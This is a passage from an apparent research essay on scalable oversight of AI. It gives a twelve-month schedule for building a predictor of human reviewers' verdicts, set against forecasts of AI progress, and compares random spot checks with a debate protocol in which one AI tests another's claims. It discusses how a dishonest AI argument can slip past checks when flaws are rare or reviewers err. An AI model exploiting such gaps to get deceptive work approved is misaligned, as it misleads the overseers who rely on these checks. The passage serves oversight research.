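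Others expect slower progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a good plan should work whether such an AI arrives then or later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. It estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

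OpenAI's figures still show task length growing fast at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October, 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

### A twelve-month schedule

Suppose an organisation starts in January 2027 and allows a year to build and test a narrow predictor. The table shows how much longer AI's time horizon would be at the end of each stage, first at METR's rate and then with a doubling time of seven months.

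| End of month | Work completed | Increase at METR's rate | Increase at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Write the specification, train reviewers and collect the first verdicts | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | Build and calibrate several predictors | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 | Rehearse on withheld fields, let an AI search for errors, and retrain | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | Run the final test on a fixed version | 10 times | 3.3 times |

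At METR's rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.33 times a year, so it grows about tenfold in a year (2^3.33 ≈ 10). If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, it would grow by a factor of about 8 to 13. A tenfold rise isn't always the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

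A predictor that withstood the AI of month 9 might fail against the AI of month 12, so developers should repeat the search for errors with the strongest model available just before they use the predictor. The final test is also slow, because ruling out an error rate of 0.01% takes about 7,500 hours of reviewers' time, or three months for 15 full-time reviewers. Anthropic finished its recent internal models only a month or two apart, and completing the test within a month would require about 45 reviewers, already trained and available.

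This project would finish well before the mid-2028 date in the forecasts, at about the same time as the late-2027 dates, and too late for the others. People may still be able to check the work of a superhuman AI researcher, but a company that handed its research to one would be relying on far more work than its staff could read. The organisation would have more time if AI companies slowed down. It can also save time by doing work that doesn't depend on the latest model in advance, such as collecting verdicts, choosing forms of argument and rehearsing with today's AI.

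A narrow predictor of typical verdicts on mathematics and code seems achievable in a year. One that predicts rare objections from particular reviewers and withstands a much stronger AI would be a large step further, and will probably be late if the shorter forecasts are right.

### What people could use instead

If a predictor isn't accurate enough to replace reviewers, operators could still use it to choose which steps reviewers check first, and have them also check a random sample of the rest.

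Without any predictor, people could judge a random sample of an argument's steps. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse such reviews when the reviewer can make mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes reviewers more likely to reject a true one. As calculated earlier, if 5% of the steps are flawed, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including a flawed step. But if reviewers mistakenly object to 1% of sound steps, and operators reject an argument at the first objection, a completely sound argument passes only 55% of the time. Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each objection would raise that to about 99%, if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

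Random sampling will usually miss a single flaw in a long argument. For most arguments, nobody knows a check that makes even one mistake easy to catch, but some problems do have one. For example, to check a computer's multiplication of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones. If any entry in the answer is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time. Five such checks miss a wrong answer at most 1 time in 32 and take far less work than repeating the multiplication.

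People can also find it hard to judge one step of an argument in isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Such unreliable verdicts would also be a problem for argument networks, because they are hard to predict and of limited use even when predicted.

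Some forms of debate need few human judgments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for cases where a dishonest argument is so complicated that the opposing AI can't efficiently find the flaw. Alice, the first AI, splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob, the second, picks one of these at random, and Alice splits it again. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges only the last claim Bob picked.

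In their example, Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 qualify. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If Alice instead says that 50 papers qualify, she may be wrong about only one, which would leave Bob a 1 in 50 chance. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

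If Bob has a one-in-four chance of success in each round, he catches a false claim in a three-round debate at least 1 time in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times, with one human judgment each time, gives a 95% chance of catching it. If Alice split every claim into 99 parts, checking them all would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. With five rounds, repeating the debate would take about 3,100 judgments.

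Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without using any knowledge of how people reach them. Further savings would have to come from such knowledge, and a predictor is one possible source of it.

The method helps least with the rigid arguments that Barstad prefers. If a conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 steps, a single false step is enough to overturn it, and Bob's random pick has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding that step. The method works better on arguments with several independent lines of support. Like other forms of debate, the protocol does not protect against mistakes that most people make.

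### Signs of being on or behind schedule

An organisation can't tell from a calendar alone whether it is on schedule, because the date of the deadline is uncertain. It can watch for these signs instead:

- **Results on mistaken verdicts.** Within the first few months, the predictor should forecast reviewers' mistakes better than the simple method, described earlier, that assumes they will agree with the AI.
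- **Coverage at a fixed error limit.** The share of cases that the predictor answers should grow without any loosening of the limit. If coverage grows only when developers accept more errors, the predictor isn't improving.
- **Resistance to new models.** Each new AI should need at least as long as the last one to find an error. If new models find errors faster, AI is improving faster than the predictor.
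- **Time to retest.** The organisation should be able to finish a full test before the next model arrives. A growing queue of untested versions means that it needs more reviewers, a narrower predictor or slower releases.
- **Unchecked work in use.** The organisation should track how much AI work it relies on that neither a person nor a validated method has checked. If that share is rising while the predictor is still in testing, the organisation is already missing its deadline, whatever the forecasts say about 2027.
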